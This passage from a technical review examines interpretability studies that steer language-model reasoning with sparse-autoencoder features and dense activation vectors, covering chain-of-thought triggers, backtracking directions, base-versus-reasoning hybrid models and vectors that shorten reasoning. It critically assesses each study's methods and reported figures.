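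The answer lengths suggest why. The prompted GPQA answers averaged 508 tokens in Qwen3-0.6B and 510 in Qwen3-4B, with standard deviations of 18 and 12. Reasoning chains normally vary more in length, so a 512-token limit was almost certainly cutting them off. LLaMA-3.3-70B averaged 495 tokens. A chain that stops before the final answer counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was good.

The limit must have been much higher for the distilled DeepSeek model, because its prompted GPQA answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. Chain of thought did help this model, raising accuracy from 34.3 to 42.9 percent, and steering raised it to 41.4 percent. The gain from steering is only about 14 more correct answers out of 198, but it is the opposite of what the explanation about GPQA predicts.

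In some models the feature also failed to start a chain on GPQA. Steered answers averaged only 18 tokens in Gemma-3-12B and 43 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and a few long answers probably account for much of the LLaMA average. Steering did produce long answers in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, but accuracy fell by 5 and 9 points, possibly again because of the limit. The GPQA results for the six models are therefore weak evidence on whether the features help with hard science questions.

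The same limit may have affected GSM8K in the Qwen models. Prompted answers from Qwen3-4B averaged 421 tokens with a standard deviation of 101, so many probably reached 512 tokens. The model's prompted score of 61.1 percent would then be too low, and steering would look closer to prompting than it is. The LLaMA results on GSM8K don't have this problem, since prompted answers averaged fewer than 270 tokens.

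### Sparse and dense vectors compared

For comparison, He and colleagues built a dense vector of the kind Zhang and Viteri used and added it at the same layer at the first output step. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, dense | GSM8K, sparse | Puzzles, direct | Puzzles, dense | Puzzles, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 61.6 |
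| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

In LLaMA, the dense vector did almost as well as the sparse feature on GSM8K, and the answers were about as long. On the puzzles it didn't start a chain of thought, and the answers still averaged three tokens. In Qwen it had no effect on either benchmark. He and colleagues suggest that a dense vector mostly captures differences specific to the dataset it came from.

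The sparse method had an advantage in this comparison, however. The researchers could test many sparse features and keep the ones that worked when turned up, but they had only one dense vector per model and could tune only its strength. They also tested the dense vector at the layer they used for the sparse features. Billa's experiments showed that a vector can fail at one layer and work at another, so the dense vector might have done better at a different layer. Having separate candidates to test is a benefit of sparse features, but a different one from finding a cleaner direction.

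Sparse features showed no advantage in another comparison. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write two solutions to each of 100 maths problems, one in words and one in symbols. They reasoned that features for commas and sentence breaks would be about equally active in both, so they ranked features by the absolute difference in activity and steered with one of the top-ranked features. For models without an autoencoder, they computed a dense direction from the same two kinds of solution.

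The two methods did about equally well in the distilled DeepSeek Llama model. On GSM8K, both raised accuracy from 82.67 to 85.67 percent. The dense direction was ahead by 3.0 points on harder maths problems from MATH and 1.9 points on high-school maths questions from MMLU. The sparse feature was ahead by 0.4 points on the fourth dataset.

Li and colleagues improved models that were already writing steps, which may be why their gains are so much smaller than those of He and colleagues. With the sparse feature, each of three models answered seven to nine more GSM8K questions correctly. Li and colleagues measured these gains on the same sample of 300 questions they used to search for the best features and settings, so some of the improvement is probably due to the search. They also took the 100 problems for finding the features from the fourth dataset, on which the distilled model gained 4.8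 points.

### Starting the reasoning or doing it

Several of the results fit the idea that feature 8629 starts a chain of thought but plays little part in the reasoning that follows. Steering it for a single step is enough to start one. When He and colleagues steered at later steps instead, the effect dropped sharply after the first step and soon disappeared. With ten features instead of one, the effect faded more gradually and the outputs were longer, which they take to mean that continuing to reason depends on several features. A simpler explanation for why late steering fails is that direct answers are often only about three tokens long, so the model may already have written its answer by the second or third step.

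Without steering, the feature was most active at the start of the output and faded quickly. Its activity was also almost uncorrelated with correctness on 200 GSM8K problems (−0.02 for chains of thought and −0.06 for direct answers). Steering the features on top of a chain-of-thought prompt added at most 4.8 points on GSM8K in any of the six models, and less than 1.5 in four of them. A feature that drove the reasoning should stay active for longer and be more active when the reasoning goes well.

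It is less clear that chain-of-thought prompts normally work by activating this feature. He and colleagues recorded the feature's highest value in the first 20 steps of each output. The average was 0.10 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.01 with a direct prompt. The correlation between this value and the type of prompt was 0.14, which accounts for only 2 percent of the variance, although they call the association strong. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the standard deviation was 0.41, four times the average. Feature values are normally zero or positive, so the feature was probably inactive in most of the chains. If so, the prompt usually starts a chain of thought without activating it.

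The steering push was also 15 times the feature's typical size before φ, and 70 times in Qwen3-4B. Like the oversized Function Vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, feature 8629 could be enough to start a chain of thought while playing little part in how a prompt starts one.

One could test whether steering works only through the first word by starting the answer with "Let" and leaving the activations alone. If accuracy rose to about 73 percent, the feature would have contributed nothing beyond that word. He and colleagues don't report this test. One could also choose the first word with steering, then discard the altered activations and let the model continue from the text. That would separate the effect of the word from any effect of later tokens attending to the altered activations.

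### What happens when features are suppressed

He and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning needs such features by suppressing them in Qwen3-4B while the prompt asked for steps. They subtracted the top 25 features' scaled contribution from the activation while the model read the prompt and throughout its output. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, while the average length rose from 421 to 479 tokens. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8 to 62.8 percent. The model still wrote at length but lost the benefit of doing so, which would be the stronger of the two kinds of necessity.

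The experiment can't show that any single direction is necessary, because it removed 25 at once, in a model where steering needed five. If suppression had removed only the benefit of writing steps, Qwen3-4B should have scored about as well as it does with direct answers, which is 34.5 percent on GSM8K and 83.2 percent on the puzzles. It scored about 20 points lower on both. The suppression may have damaged the model more generally, and longer outputs may also have pushed more answers past the length limit.

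A comparison with 25 equally active features unrelated to the prompt would help, but the paper has none. The researchers also tuned how much to subtract for each dataset. If they subtracted more than the features' full contribution, they made that contribution negative, which is a stronger intervention than ablation.

Another experiment also produced output that stayed long while getting worse. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed three features at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose the features with the most total activity on easy maths problems and suppressed them only while the model wrote its chain of thought. The formatting of formulas and final answers got worse. Suppressing one of the three also made the model write longer, more repetitive text with more remarks about its own thinking.

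Cheng and colleagues conclude that coherent chains of thought depend on a few specialized features working together. But the features with the most total activity may just be active on many tokens, and suppressing them could disrupt almost any kind of writing. Long, degraded output after suppression is therefore weak evidence that those features are specific to reasoning.

### Features chosen by the words around them

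Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for features in the middle of long chains of thought. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary written solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the reasoning, of the sort of "maybe", "but" and "wait". They then scored each feature in the distilled Llama model's layer 19 by

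score = p × H^0.7 − q

where p is the feature's share of all feature activity within a few tokens of those words, and q is its share everywhere else. H is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. This gave 200 features, of which the researchers judged 46 to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection after examining them by hand.

Their best-known result is that turning up one feature, number 61104, raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, which is four more correct answers on a 30-problem exam. The feature also made the answers slightly shorter, although Galichin and colleagues connect better performance with longer thinking. The two gains reported together in the abstract, 2.2 points in accuracy and 20.5 percent in reasoning length, come from different features. The feature that lengthened reasoning by 20.5 percent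 on MATH problems raised accuracy on them by only 0.8 points.

Most of the 46 features didn't help. Nine raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by at least half a point, and the researchers kept these nine for the final tests, along with one that shortened answers. The MATH gains therefore come partly from how the features were selected. On GPQA, which the researchers had not used to select features, the two best features added about eight correct answers out of 198.

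The researchers amplified these features when the model was already reasoning, so the features are different from a trigger. They may also depend on training in a way that feature 8629 does not, since feature 8629 comes from an instruction-tuned model that was not trained to write long chains. Galichin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model and found none of the 46 features in it. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. After they continued training the autoencoder on reasoning text and the distilled model's activations, 51 to 60 percent of the features appeared. However, a direction can exist in a model without being one of its autoencoder's features, and a direction that had only rotated during training could also miss the 0.7 threshold.

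### Inserting words into ordinary text

A feature that is active near "wait" might only detect the word. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting words like "wait" into text that contains no reasoning. They questioned the common practice of finding features by contrast. For example, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from two Pythia models solving GSM8K problems with a chain-of-thought prompt and swapped them into runs without one.

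Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour words over the reasoning itself. Suppose reasoning text always contains one cue, with strength 1 along a single direction. The reasoning has the same total strength, measured as vector length, but is spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. In their simplified model, the penalty for active features shrinks every value by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue shrinks to 0.8 and all 100 reasoning components become zero. Real autoencoders learn their directions and could find better ones, so the simplified model only shows how the problem could arise.

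The experiments covered six open-weight models and 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Each combination was tested using the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. A few of the words and short phrases that activated each feature most were inserted into the web text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became significantly more active.

This range includes small effects, and each feature's result is the largest from several ways of inserting the words. The share of features with an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large, was between 23 and 66 percent in the 14 combinations in the main results. Results varied considerably between layers. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, 55 of the 100 features for one dataset did not respond to the inserted words.

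Ma and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to guess what each of 248 features that had not responded detects. In up to ten rounds, Gemini wrote non-reasoning text that might activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that might not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The standard was strict because a feature had to stay active under every paraphrase and inactive on every imitation, while a capable model searched for exceptions. Running the same search on an uncontroversial feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would show whether any feature can pass. Even if the result is right, it applies only to single features selected by their activity. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly.

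They also steered three features in Gemma-3-12B, and none improved accuracy on the AIME or GPQA. Two of them lowered GPQA accuracy from 37.9 percent to 20.2 and 13.6 percent. He and colleagues kept only features that had already helped when amplified, so these results don't contradict theirs.

He et al. ran their own control for wording by asking LLaMA-3.1-8B to restate each problem step by step, using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but without any calculation. Feature 8629 was even less active with this imitation prompt than with the direct prompt. It was much more active when they told the model to think carefully, explain how it got the answer or solve the problem carefully. They conclude that the feature is linked to reasoning computation and not to surface formatting.

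The control shows that those three words are not enough to activate the feature, and the other prompts show that the feature doesn't depend on the phrase "step by step". But the control leaves out "Let", the word that steering makes most likely. The word-insertion test would not rule out the possibility that the feature simply promotes "Let" either. He and colleagues selected the feature from activations recorded before the model had written anything, so it could make "Let" more likely without activating when the word appears in a text.

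All the prompts that activated the feature strongly also end by telling the model to write "Therefore, the answer is" and then its answer. The direct prompt has no such instruction, and neither does the imitation prompt as the paper quotes it. This instruction, which comes just before the output begins, could therefore be activating the feature. Adding it to the direct and imitation prompts would test this.

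## Separate directions for separate reasoning behaviours

In a long chain of thought, a model restates the problem, does a calculation, checks it, expresses uncertainty about the result, and sometimes drops an approach and tries another. On one view, reasoning consists of separate operations like these, plus a decision about when to use each one. If so, a single direction could start a chain of thought, as feature 8629 seems to, or control one of the operations, but it couldn't capture reasoning as a whole.

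A model may be able to perform a reasoning operation but fail to use it when it would help. For example, it may be able to check a calculation when a prompt asks for it, yet hardly ever do so unprompted. Training it to check at the right moments would then raise its accuracy without teaching it a new skill. Another model may be unable to check calculations at all. Steering can help tell these cases apart. If adding a vector to a base model's activations makes it check its work competently, the model probably had the skill already and only failed to use it at the right moments.

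### Vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (June 2025) looked for directions for individual reasoning behaviours in three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (Llama 8B, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 14B). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. The distilled models generated a chain of thought for each task, and GPT-4o split these into passages and labelled each passage.

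In one example, the model works on a riddle about something that has cities but no houses and rivers but no water. It considers a city without residential buildings, which GPT-4o labelled as testing an example. GPT-4o labelled the next sentence, which begins "Wait, perhaps", as backtracking. The other labels were starting on the task, deduction, recalling facts and expressing uncertainty.

On 100 of the tasks, five distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per answer on average, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. Both groups spent similar shares of their sentences on starting and on deduction. The distilled models did more backtracking, expressed more uncertainty and tested more examples, while the ordinary models spent more of their answers recalling facts. Venhoff and colleagues therefore computed steering vectors for these four behaviours:

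u = (mean of h in passages with the label) − (mean of h over all the data)

For each passage, they averaged the activations of up to ten tokens, including the token just before the passage, so that the vector would also cover the point where the model switches to the behaviour. They then scaled each vector to the length of the average activation.

To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector there would change the next-token probabilities, using

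ΔL ≈ u · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the measure of change L with respect to the activation. This needs far less computation than adding the vector at every layer and rerunning the model. The scores peaked in the middle layers. In Llama, the researchers chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours, in the larger Qwen layer 24 or 29 of 48, and in the smaller one layers 15 to 18 of 28. They ignored high scores in Llama's earliest layers, where the vectors closely resembled those of particular input tokens.

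The formula can't be exactly what they computed. They describe L as a KL divergence. If it measures the distance from the original output, it is at its minimum when nothing has been added, so its gradient there is zero and every layer would score zero. They presumably used a related measure, but the paper doesn't specify it.

The steering test is more important than the layer search. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector generally raised the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as that behaviour, and subtracting it lowered the share. But Venhoff and colleagues had also used GPT-4o's labels to compute the vectors, so a vector that mainly makes the model write "Wait" could pass the test too. They did not test random vectors for comparison, even though their own were as long as the average activation. They also did not test whether more backtracking led to more correct answers.

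### How separate the directions are

Most of the vectors had low cosine similarities with one another, so Venhoff and colleagues conclude that most of the behaviours have distinct directions. The vectors for backtracking and expressing uncertainty were moderately similar, which makes sense because a model often expresses uncertainty before it changes its approach.

The method used to compute the vectors partly guarantees this. Subtracting the average over all the data removes whatever all the passages have in common. Suppose the average activation is (5, 1, 0) for backtracking, (5, 0, 1) for uncertainty and (5, 0, 0) overall. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but after the subtraction they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. The subtraction removes the shared 5, which might be what distinguishes a chain of thought from a direct answer.

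Low cosine similarities between these vectors therefore show that the behaviours differ, but are not evidence against an additional direction that they all share. Zhang and Viteri's vector, which comes from contrasting step-by-step answers with immediate ones, would keep such a shared component.

### A backtracking direction that the base model doesn't use

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training creates a behaviour's direction or the base model already has it. It studies backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. The reasoning model generated chains of thought for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Both models then processed the same chains, yielding one vector from each model's activations.

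Ward and colleagues' vector worked best when they computed it from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The model has not yet written "Wait" at that point, so the vector is less likely to encode the word itself.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model at layer 10 increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own vector. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of 42 degrees), which is very close for a space of 4,096 dimensions. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

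The base model thus has the direction but doesn't respond to it in the same way, so what a direction does depends on the layers that come after it. Suppose that in both models a coordinate h₁ rises when an approach is going badly. The reasoning model's later layers compute the log-odds of changing approach as

s = 4h₁ − 3

while the base model's later layers always give s = −3. Adding 1 to h₁ raises the reasoning model's probability of changing approach from 5 to 73 percent and leaves the base model's at 5 percent. In the notation used earlier, r is the same in both models, but J(x) is different. The name "backtracking direction" fits the vector in the reasoning model only. In the base model it represents something else, which Ward and colleagues suspect is more abstract but could not identify.

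They made several checks that the first Venhoff study lacked. Random noise, the overall average activation, and the vectors for deduction and for starting on a task all had much less effect than the backtracking vector, although noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. The logit lens did not link the base model's layer 10 vector to "wait" or "but". It did link vectors from later layers to those words, but those vectors steered the model less well. Directly making one word more likely therefore doesn't explain the effect, though the reasoning model's later layers could still use the vector to do this.

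The direction was a poor indicator of backtracking. Its projection was positive in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked where the direction was absent. This is the reverse of the earlier toy example, in which a direction was perfectly readable but had no effect. Small pushes along the direction also had little effect. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several signals, including this direction, to determine when to backtrack.

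The researchers measured backtracking crudely, by counting how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". When the model was not steered, GPT-4o judged that 63 percent of the sentences containing "wait" showed backtracking. With strong steering, the figure fell to 48 percent, so some of the extra uses of the word may not mark a change of approach. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they confirmed about 83 percent. The count could also miss backtracking in the base model, which might reconsider a solution without using either word.

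### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If a base model lacks only the timing of reasoning behaviours, supplying that timing should make it reason as well as the reasoning model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid model that does this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The final version, published at ICML in 2026, covers nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The method has four steps.

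1. Find the categories. The reasoning model writes chains of thought, and the researchers average its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features, where others have tens of thousands, learns to rebuild these averages. Another language model reads the sentences that activate each feature most and gives it a name, such as "Performing Calculations" or "Problem Decomposition".
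2. Find the disagreements. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions. Wherever its most likely next token differs from the one in the solution, that position becomes a training example, and the autoencoder assigns it to a category.
3. Train one vector per category. Gradient descent looks for the vector that makes the base model most likely to predict the reasoning model's token at these positions.
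4. Run the hybrid. The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. Where they disagree about the next token, the autoencoder chooses a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model gets the vector for that category.

The intervention at a token of category c is

h′ = h + α(h, c) V_c

where V_c is the category's vector, and a small network trained together with the vectors sets the strength α from the base model's activation. Each category therefore has one fixed direction, but the size of the push varies with the text.

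The result is the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

If the base model scores 60 percent, the reasoning model 80 and the hybrid 75, the hybrid recovers 15 of the 20 points between the two models, so the recovery is 75 percent. The recoveries below come from the abstract of the final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

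| How the reasoning models learned | Reasoning models | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | about 76% | 5–12% |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 1.5B, 14B and 32B, Llama 8B | about 11% | 12–24% |

The Open-Reasoner-Zero models started from Qwen2.5 base models. The ninth reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, learned through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and belongs to neither group. Its hybrid steered 22 to 29 percent of tokens.

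Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They cite a second finding as support. The vectors were trained to predict the reasoning model's tokens, and they did so much better for models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues call the two findings independent, but the hybrid uses these same vectors, so it is bound to recover less when the vectors predict the tokens badly.

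Distillation also tends to move a model's writing further from its base model's than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so its text tends to stay fairly close to the base model's. A distilled model copies the vocabulary and style of a much larger model, so training vectors to predict its next tokens would be harder even if the underlying skills were the same.

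The categories the hybrids used differ in the same way. With Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on MATH problems, 37 percent of the steered tokens belonged to "Performing Calculations" and 12 percent to "Numeric Calculation Steps". These are ordinary parts of a worked solution that many base models can already write. With the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen, 82 percent of the steered tokens belonged to "Problem Restatement" and 17 percent to "Metacognitive Markers", so one vector accounted for most of the steering in that pair.

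Some of the 76 percent could also come from ordinary chain of thought. The base models and hybrids got a prompt with only the question, while the reasoning models also got a request to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors, not the prompt. But the gap then includes whatever the base model would have gained from the same request. With the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model, about 30 percent of the steered tokens belonged to "Answer Declarations", so part of that gain may come from stating the answer clearly. Giving the base model a step-by-step prompt and an instruction about the answer's format would show how much of the gap remains for the vectors to close.

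### The first version and its ablations

In the first version, posted in October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues made the broader claim that reasoning models in general learn when to use operations the base model already has. The table gives accuracy in percent for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, in that order.

| Base model | Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH | Gap recovered on MATH |
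|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled Qwen 1.5B | 83.8 / 80.8 / 80.8 | 66.2 / 68.4 / 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled Llama 8B | 37.8 / 63.4 / 83.4 | 27.8 / 29.6 / 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled Qwen 14B | 90.8 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 59.1 / 74.6 / 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled Qwen 32B | 92.6 / 94.4 / 94.8 | 59.4 / 74.6 / 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6 / 94.8 / 96.4 | 63.4 / 84.4 / 86.4 | 91% |

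The first version presented these results as strong evidence about reinforcement learning, although four of the five reasoning models were distilled and the final version classifies the fifth as mixed. Recovery is also a poor measure when the gap is small. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen's 82 percent recovery on GSM8K is only 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. The last two rows use the same base model, but its MATH score differs by four points between them.

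In the earlier version, the two larger distilled models had recoveries of nearly 60 percent on MATH, far above the final version's average of 11 percent. One likely reason is that the earlier hybrid relied more on the reasoning model. At each steered token, the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. It tried six strengths for the 32-billion-parameter models and up to 50 combinations of strength and number of earlier tokens to steer for the smaller ones. When Venhoff and colleagues reduced the number of combinations, the hybrid's accuracy fell from 63.4 to 54.6 percent on GSM8K for Llama and from 74.6 to 69.4 percent on MATH for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The final version is a better test because the small network that sets α replaces this selection by the reasoning model.

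The earlier hybrid also had a general vector, trained on randomly chosen pieces of reasoning to capture what they share, such as writing in the first person. Ablations for the first version removed one component at a time, using the QwQ pair on MATH.

| Setting | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random unit vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector and category vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
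| Complete hybrid | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% |

Venhoff and colleagues emphasize that the complete hybrid does best, and the right category vectors add 6.6 points over randomly chosen ones, or 33 more correct answers out of 500. But the general vector alone accounts for 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain, so nearly two thirds of the improvement in the pair with the highest recovery came without separate directions for separate behaviours. Some of that portion may be due to the reasoning model's choice among candidate tokens, if that choice was still in place.

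This fits the idea that chains of thought share a large common part. The autoencoder's directions also support it, because their cosines with one another were close to 1.0. Venhoff and colleagues had planned to use these cosines to check that the categories were independent, but the values hardly differed between autoencoders, so they asked GPT-4.1-mini to compare the written descriptions instead. The steering vectors were trained separately and may be further apart. Still, the evidence that the categories are distinct comes mostly from how a language model described them.

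Two of the ablations are weaker evidence than they seem. The random vectors had length 1, which may be so short compared with the trained vectors that adding them had almost no effect. The result is indeed almost the same as with the general vector alone. The random choice of categories tests whether the hybrid needs the right operation at each point, although Venhoff and colleagues describe it as a test of timing. To test timing, they would need to apply the right mix of vectors at the wrong moments.

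### What the reasoning model contributes to the hybrid

The hybrid needs the complete reasoning model at every step, so it can't replace that model to save compute, though that was not its purpose. This dependence also complicates the conclusion that the base model does the reasoning. The hybrid uses the reasoning model to find where its continuation would differ from the base model's, then steers the base model along a direction optimised by gradient descent to produce the reasoning model's token.

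In the first version, Venhoff and colleagues argued that 15 vectors contain too little information to determine the right words for hundreds of different problems. This is true of the vectors, but the hybrid applies them in a different sequence for every problem. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and the hybrid steers 50 of them, with one of the 15 vectors each time. The choice of vectors can transmit up to 195 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and the choice of positions another 230. Specifying a whole number below 10,000 takes only 14 bits. Most of this capacity probably has nothing to do with the final answer, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out that the reasoning model is supplying part of the solution.

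An example from the final version shows why this is hard to settle. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B first gets 1, then writes that this seems too low and starts checking by hand. It tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, confirms that these values satisfy three of the constraints, and correctly answers 17. The unsteered base model fails to solve the problem.

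The hybrid should bring out operations like the doubt and the check. But the values 8, −8 and 1 appear without a derivation. The base model may have reproduced them from a similar problem once the steering led it to try specific values, which would fit the view that it lacked only the timing of its reasoning steps. The steering could also have influenced the numbers, since "Performing Calculations" was one of the most used categories in this answer.

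A natural comparison would insert the reasoning model's own tokens instead of applying the vectors. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially changes the next-token probabilities at only a small fraction of positions, then lets a base model write while taking a few tokens from the trained model. Running this experiment at exactly the positions where the hybrid steers would give an upper limit on how well the vectors could work. If the vectors came close to that limit, a handful of fixed directions could replace the reasoning model's exact words, though not its choice of where to steer.

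Testing the timing alone would require a rule that doesn't use the reasoning model while the hybrid runs. For instance, a classifier could learn from the base model's activations when to apply each vector. If accuracy stayed high, a simple timing rule would be most of what the base model lacked. A simpler approach uses no rule and trains a single vector to increase reward, using only the base model.

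### Whether the base model can backtrack

The result of Ward and colleagues seems at first to contradict the title of the hybrid paper. If base models already know how to reason, a backtracking vector should make them backtrack. The first version of that paper still cites Ward and colleagues as early support for its hypothesis, because they had found the direction itself in the base model.

The choice of models mostly resolves the contradiction. Ward and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, which is also one of the four distilled pairs in the hybrid experiments. The hybrid built from this pair recovered only 3.5 percent of the gap on MATH in the first version and practically nothing in the final one. Both studies therefore suggest that this base model lacks some of what the distilled model can do. Ward and colleagues' result suggests this may be because distillation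 trained the later layers to respond in a new way to a direction that was already there, in which case "installing a new mechanism" would not require a new direction.

The agreement is limited because the hybrid experiment with Llama mostly steered behaviours other than backtracking. On MATH, 60 percent of the steered tokens belonged to three categories for restating the question and calculating. In the first version, the hybrid did recover 56 percent of the gap on GSM8K, using the reasoning model to help choose tokens. The failure of a difference-in-means vector at layer 10 also doesn't rule out that another vector could make the base model backtrack.

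*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of reflection, meaning revisiting and revising earlier steps, in a base model. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6 percent of its answers to 500 MATH problems, but in 18.6 percent of cases when it continued a distilled model's reasoning that had been cut off just before the word "wait". The paper also reports that a single difference-in-means vector could increase or reduce reflection in both the base model and the distilled one. *ReflCtrl* (2025) uses the same kind of vector to control how often a model reflects, and both papers use their vectors to save tokens.

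The difference from Llama has several possible explanations. Zhu and colleagues took their vector from the token immediately before "wait", while Ward and colleagues took theirs from 8 to 13 tokens earlier. The first vector could therefore work in a base model just by making "wait" more likely as the next word. To limit other differences in wording, Zhu and colleagues compared identical tokens, such as full stops, with and without a reflection after them. This comparison doesn't separate the decision to reflect from the word that follows. The Qwen base model may also have seen more text with reflection in pretraining. In one of its spontaneous reflections it wrote "Reconsider", a word that Ward and colleagues' measure would have missed.

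Experiments on distilled models can't settle whether reinforcement learning teaches a model only when to use reasoning behaviours. The missing experiment is to run Ward and colleagues' test on a base model and a reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning, such as Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and have people judge whether the model really changes its approach. If the final version of the hybrid paper is right, a backtracking vector should work in the base model as well as in the reasoning model.

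## Directions that shorten or lengthen reasoning

A vector that makes a model backtrack less will usually also shorten its chain of thought. The amount of reasoning might therefore have its own direction, separate from whatever controls whether the model reasons at all. Finding it would be useful because reasoning models often keep checking an answer long after finding it. This is called overthinking, and the extra tokens add delay and expense.

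### Steering away from checking and switching

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used keywords to sort the steps in a chain of thought into three types. In execution steps the model works on the problem, in reflection steps it checks its work, and in transition steps it switches to another approach. A step counted as reflection if it began with "Wait" or contained a phrase such as "let me check", and as transition if it began with "Alternatively" or contained "another way". All other steps counted as execution.

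The models put a blank line between steps. SEAL records the activation at the blank line that opens each step and computes

S = (mean of h for execution steps) − (mean of h for reflection and transition steps)

from a model's solutions to 1,000 MATH training problems. While the model writes a new answer, SEAL adds S at every blank line. The table shows accuracy in percent and average length in tokens, before and after steering. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, while sampling draws it at random according to the model's probabilities.

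| Model and decoding | MATH, accuracy | MATH, tokens | LiveCodeBench, accuracy | LiveCodeBench, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, greedy | 67.0 → 78.0 | 4,526 → 3,154 | 18.5 → 28.5 | 8,205 → 6,923 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, sampling | 79.9 → 81.6 | 4,021 → 2,976 | 29.6 → 32.2 | 7,639 → 6,468 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, greedy | 85.8 → 89.4 | 3,389 → 2,661 | 44.5 → 51.7 | 6,856 → 5,974 |
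| Distilled Qwen 7B, sampling | 89.7 → 91.3 | 3,334 → 2,695 | 49.7 → 56.3 | 6,609 → 5,871 |
| QwQ-32B, sampling | 91.1 → 92.5 | 3,650 → 3,160 | 76.2 → 82.8 | 5,610 → 4,959 |

The 11-point gain in the first row is the paper's headline result, but the same model gains 12.9 points without steering when sampling replaces greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can trap reasoning models in endless repetition, which is why DeepSeek advises against it, so much of the 11-point gain probably came from breaking these loops. With sampling, steering adds only 1.4 to 1.7 points on MATH, though it still shortens answers by 13 to 26 percent. The 6.6-point gains on programming problems in the two larger models are more impressive because the vector came from maths.

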